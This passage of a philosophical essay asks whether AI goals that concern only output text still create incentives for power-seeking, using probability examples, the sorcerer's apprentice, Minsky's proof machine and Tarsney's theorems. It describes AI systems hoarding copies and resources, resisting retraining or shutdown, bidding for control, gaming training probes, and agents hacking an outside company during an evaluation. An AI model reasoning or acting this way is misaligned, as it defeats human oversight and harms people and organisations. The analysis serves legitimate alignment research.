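In the first row, the system has to do little more than choose the string. The memory and the network still have to work, but once the system outputs the line, nothing can undo the result. In the second row, the system has made its choice by nine o'clock, but a disk may fail overnight or an employee may delete the entry. Making a backup would help, as would persuading the employee to leave the log alone.

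In the third row, the depositor writes half of the text. The model can avoid "at risk" in its own messages, but it can keep her from typing the phrase only by influencing what she thinks or wants to discuss. It might reassure her, change the subject or end the conversation early.

The goals in the second, third and fifth rows have targets that mention only text, but they are not text-directed by the exact definition, because the log, the depositor and other writers can vary while the model's output stays the same. The fourth goal is text-directed if we count everything the model ever publishes as one long string. But this goal still gives the model a reason to act on the world, because whoever retrains the model affects what it will publish later.

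This reason gets stronger as the period gets longer. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each day that somebody retrains the model to publish "at risk". The goal for a single morning then succeeds with a probability of 99.9 percent, but the chance that all 3,650 lines over ten years read "sound" is only 2.6 percent. If the system could halve the daily risk, these figures would rise to 99.95 and 16 percent. The same protection is worth about 270 times as much to the system with the ten-year goal. (This assumes that a retrained model still counts as the same model. Otherwise retraining simply ends the series and does the goal no harm.)

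A goal that covers a long period does not always give a model a reason to stay switched on. If the goal is for every line the model publishes to read "sound", the model cannot fail if it never publishes again, so shutdown would be the safest outcome. But if the goal is to publish "sound" as many times as possible, each day switched off reduces the total. Describing both goals as "wanting to write 'sound'" would miss this difference.

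### One inscription or some inscription

The goal about the log could be for one particular entry to survive, or for the log to contain any entry that reads "sound".

The philosopher W. V. Quine discussed this ambiguity in 1956. Someone who says "I want a sloop" (a kind of sailing boat) may have a particular boat in mind, or may only want what Quine called "relief from slooplessness". S. Marc Cohen (2008) writes the two readings in logical notation, where ∃x means "there is some x such that":

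∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I wish that I have x)

I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I have x)

On the first reading, there is a sloop that the speaker wants. On the second, no sloop has to exist, since someone can want a boat that nobody has built yet. Quine thought verbs such as "want" have two senses, while Cohen raises the possibility that the readings differ only in where "there is" stands in the sentence. Philosophers call the first reading *de re*, about the thing, and the second *de dicto*, about what is said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* warns that people have used these terms in several ways.

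If Bennett was right that nobody can aim at a particular event in advance, a system that has not yet published anything can only have the second kind of goal, which is to produce some inscription of "sound". Once the line is in the log, the system could also want that particular entry to survive, as a collector may want an original letter but not a photocopy. We could tell the two goals apart by offering to replace the entry with an exact copy, since a system that wants only some inscription has no reason to object.

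The two goals also call for different means. If the goal is for one particular entry to survive, copies are useless and the system has to guard the original. If the original burns, the goal has failed for good. If any inscription will do, the system can make copies, and it can start again even after losing them all. The copies can be anywhere unless the goal also specifies a place.

### Another copy

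If copies count, a system may never have enough of them. *Task (AI goal)*, an article on Arbital, a website that hosts many of Yudkowsky's writings on AI, explains why using the sorcerer's apprentice. Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Suppose the broomstick maximises expected utility, where utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. This goal looks modest because it concerns one cauldron, has a deadline, and gives no outcome a utility above 1.

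But when the cauldron looks full, the broomstick can't be certain that it is, because its cameras or memory may be faulty. Under Cromwell's Rule, a reasoner should not assign a probability of exactly 1 to such a claim. Another bucket makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full, and the broomstick has no reason to stop, so it keeps pouring.

We can work this out for the log. Suppose an entry has a probability of 0.9999 of surviving until tomorrow, and the model can store further copies that survive or fail independently, each with the same probability. The target fails only if every copy is lost, so with n copies it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.0001ⁿ:

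| Copies | Probability that "sound" survives | Gain from the last copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 2 | 0.99999999 | about 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.999999999999 | about 0.00000001 |

The probability of success never reaches 1, so a system that maximises it always gains from making another copy. A system that accepts any plan with a probability of at least 0.999 can stop after the first copy. A system that counts its effort against a plan can also stop, though a little later. If the effort of making each copy counts for a millionth as much as success, the second copy is worth making and the third is not. Even if that effort counted for ten thousand times less, the system would make only one more copy.

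Assuming that copies fail independently leaves out much of the danger. Suppose all the copies are in one building, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that a fire destroys it. However many copies the building holds, the probability that one survives can't exceed 0.999999. A maximiser whose goal concerns only one word in one log will therefore want a second building, and then protection against anything that could destroy both. It would also want to remove the access of any employee who has permission to delete every copy.

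This argument applies less to a goal about the emission itself. Checking whether a cauldron is full is useful only because one can add water if it isn't. If the goal is for this morning's line to read "sound", an afternoon check could reveal a mistake but could not correct it. Extra resources could help only beforehand, by making the right line more certain to appear.

Whether a one-time goal gives an agent reason to hoard resources depends on the deadline. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. He argues that hoarding resources would be irrational for her because it would delay the milk. That seems right until she has delivered it. Afterwards, she could still check whether the milk arrived, because if it didn't, late milk would be better than none.

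Even a deadline does not fully remove the problem, since the agent's clock might be wrong and the morning might not be over. An agent with no other goals and no reason to save effort could spend all afternoon acting on this tiny possibility. But even a very slight reason to stop would outweigh it, which is much less true of a goal that stays open for years.

### A machine that only has to answer

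The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for a failure in which an AI system devotes most of the available resources to infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion guide to part of his book *Superintelligence*, even goals that seem limited can lead to this. An agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips will always do better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping once it has apparently made them.

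Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an older example. He suggested that a machine designed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers, even though it was asked only for an answer.

This case is harder for the defender than the paperclip case, because the machine's goal may be text-directed even by the exact definition. Whether a string is a correct proof, like whether 7 × 8 is 56, does not depend on what happens in the world. So whether the machine achieves its goal of emitting a correct proof or disproof depends only on which string it emits, and the goal covers only one output.

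The machine still has a use for the Earth's resources because it has to compute which string to emit. The bank's model can output "sound" without a search, but finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes computation. We saw earlier that a text-directed goal gives a system no reason to prefer a plan that brings control if control doesn't change the probability of any string. Here it does, because more computers make the machine more likely to find a correct proof.

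A narrow goal therefore ensures that a system uses narrow means only if the system can already find the string it needs or has little time to search. A machine that had to answer by noon would gain little from starting to build power stations at eleven, but without a deadline, building them might be the best first step. After finding a proof, the machine might also recheck each step to increase the probability that the proof is correct, just as the broomstick adds more water to increase the probability that the cauldron is full.

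The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, objects that stories about AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He says that being smart is different from wanting something, and that a clever machine need not want to dominate anybody. I think this is true but does not answer Minsky, whose machine also has no wish to dominate and takes the computers only because they help it find a proof.

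One participant in the discussion objected that people settle for solutions that are good enough, as the economist Herbert Simon observed, and that any sensibly designed mind would do the same. Another added that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped calculating. But an unpaid bill stops a machine only if someone can cut off its power, and nobody could do that to a machine that had taken over the power stations. A machine would stop of its own accord because of the bill only if its goal included the cost.

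### What a system would risk for more power

Tarsney's work on power helps to estimate how strong these incentives are. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome. One position is more powerful than another, in a strong sense, if the agent can still choose every lottery it had before and can also adjust any of them by shifting a little probability from any outcome to any other. He proves that an agent that maximises expected utility will almost certainly prefer such a position, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes, and that it will accept at least some small risk to reach it.

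This seems to include agents whose only goal is to output a string. But a set cannot extend another in every direction if the agent could already make some outcome certain, because that outcome's probability cannot rise above 1. If the bank's model can emit "sound" with complete certainty, the theorem does not apply, and more power would not help the model achieve its goal. If Cromwell's Rule rules out complete certainty, the theorem may apply, but more power would raise the chance of success by at most the tiny probability that the model would otherwise fail to emit the word.

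Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and a system can make a bid for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. Suppose also that if the bid fails, so does the goal. The bid is then worth making only if it is more likely to succeed than the system is to reach its goal without it. A system whose goal is for its log entry to last until tomorrow already has a 99.99 percent chance of success, so it should decline any bid with more than a 0.01 percent chance of failing. A system whose goal is ten years of "sound" has only a 2.6 percent chance, so even a bid that fails 97 percent of the time would improve its odds.

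Tarsney makes a corresponding exception. He expects most agents that maximise expected utility to be tempted by nearly absolute power, unless seeking it has serious downsides or their prospects without it are already very good. An agent fits this exception well if its goal has a narrow range and the string is easy to produce. A narrow range does not bring Minsky's machine under the exception, because its prospects without more computers may be poor.

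### Bounded tasks

Yudkowsky proposed building systems that carry out limited tasks for their users instead of pursuing open-ended goals of their own. Arbital defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by optimising a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task. The broomstick's goal is bounded in space and time, but it is still not a task for a maximiser, because more effort always slightly raises expected utility.

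The suggested repair is to change how the system chooses. The broomstick could accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, carry it out and then do nothing more. Arbital concludes that this version appears to be a task, since there is no endless series of plans that each meet the criterion better by using more effort.

But a threshold permits the broomstick to stop without requiring it to. Flooding the workshop also has a probability above 0.95 of filling the cauldron, so that plan is acceptable too, just as a billion copies of the log entry satisfy a threshold of 0.999 as well as one copy does. The rule also puts no limit on side effects, and as Arbital points out, the broomstick could destroy the world after one o'clock without violating it. The broomstick could also hand the job to another machine that maximises. Finally, someone has to set the threshold, and if they choose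 0.9999999 in the fire example, even a system that stops once it reaches the threshold will need a second building.

Even if an AI system's main goal has only limited uses for resources, the system may contain a process that tries to save memory "as far as possible", and that process could have unlimited uses for them. Arbital's *Limited AGI* therefore proposes that a system should want or try to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organisation. It also discusses impact penalties, which would make a system not want to carry out larger plans. Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) treats these as research problems. Its example is a system that can paint all cars pink without filling everything within its reach with pink cars.

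People have also tried to write the limits into the request. In the discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant suggested restricting the computing cycles, energy and area the system may use, and asking for only 89 to 95 percent certainty. Another proposed "make ten paperclips and then do nothing", without disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual, and argued that no destructive plan could satisfy this request. That is true if the request is understood as people would ordinarily mean it. But a system that applied it literally could not act, because making ten paperclips disturbs the world a little, just as publishing "sound" warms a processor, so somebody still has to specify which disturbances matter.

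For a goal about text, part of this work is already done, because the target is easy to state exactly and usually easy to check. But stating the target in tokens doesn't limit effort or side effects, so those limits still have to be added.

### Goals that end with the episode

Developers could also try to limit a goal's range through training. In *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes goals that extend beyond the training episode from goals that do not. He defines an episode as the period over which training directly pushes the system to care about results. If developers score the bank's model every evening on that day alone, the episode is one day. A system that cares only about the current episode has no use for power next year, so it has no reason to behave well now in order to get it.

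Confining a goal to the episode restricts a system less when the episode is longer. If developers train the system on projects that take months, such a goal can still justify months of preparation. Even in a short episode, the system may look for help wherever its actions can reach. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed a sealed room to keep the system from affecting anything outside before the episode ended.

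In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating without such a room broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

If METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is right about the motive, the agents attacked an outside company to succeed in one evaluation. So a fairly narrow goal can lead to action far beyond its range. But the incident is weaker evidence about goals that concern only a string. A passing score depends on the scorer as well as on what an agent submits, so the goal of getting one is world-directed, and an agent with that goal would unsurprisingly investigate the scorer. The incident doesn't confirm the certainty argument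 either, because an agent that doesn't know how its work will be scored can gain much more than a last ten-thousandth by finding out. We also can't tell from the apparent motive whether any of the agents had goals that would have outlasted the evaluation.

It is also unclear whether training on short episodes produces goals with a short range. One system might have the goal of making today's line read "sound", and another the goal of making as many lines as possible read "sound". Both would normally publish the same word every morning and receive the same reward. The wider goal may even be simpler, since it doesn't have to specify today. Experiments by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike have already shown a similar mismatch, in which some systems kept cooperating with their later selves although the algorithm was set to maximise only the current round's reward.

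Training can separate the two systems only when their goals lead to different outputs. Suppose an operator offers to let the model publish "sound" undisturbed for the next hundred days if it publishes "at risk" today. The system with the narrow goal refuses, and the one with the wider goal accepts. If the developers reward "sound" and score each day separately, accepting loses today's reward, so training discourages the wider goal. Such offers are probably rare in ordinary training, but developers could add them on purpose. A system with the wider goal might still refuse if it recognised the offer as part of its training, because accepting would lead the developers to change its goal, and it would then publish "sound" on fewer days overall.
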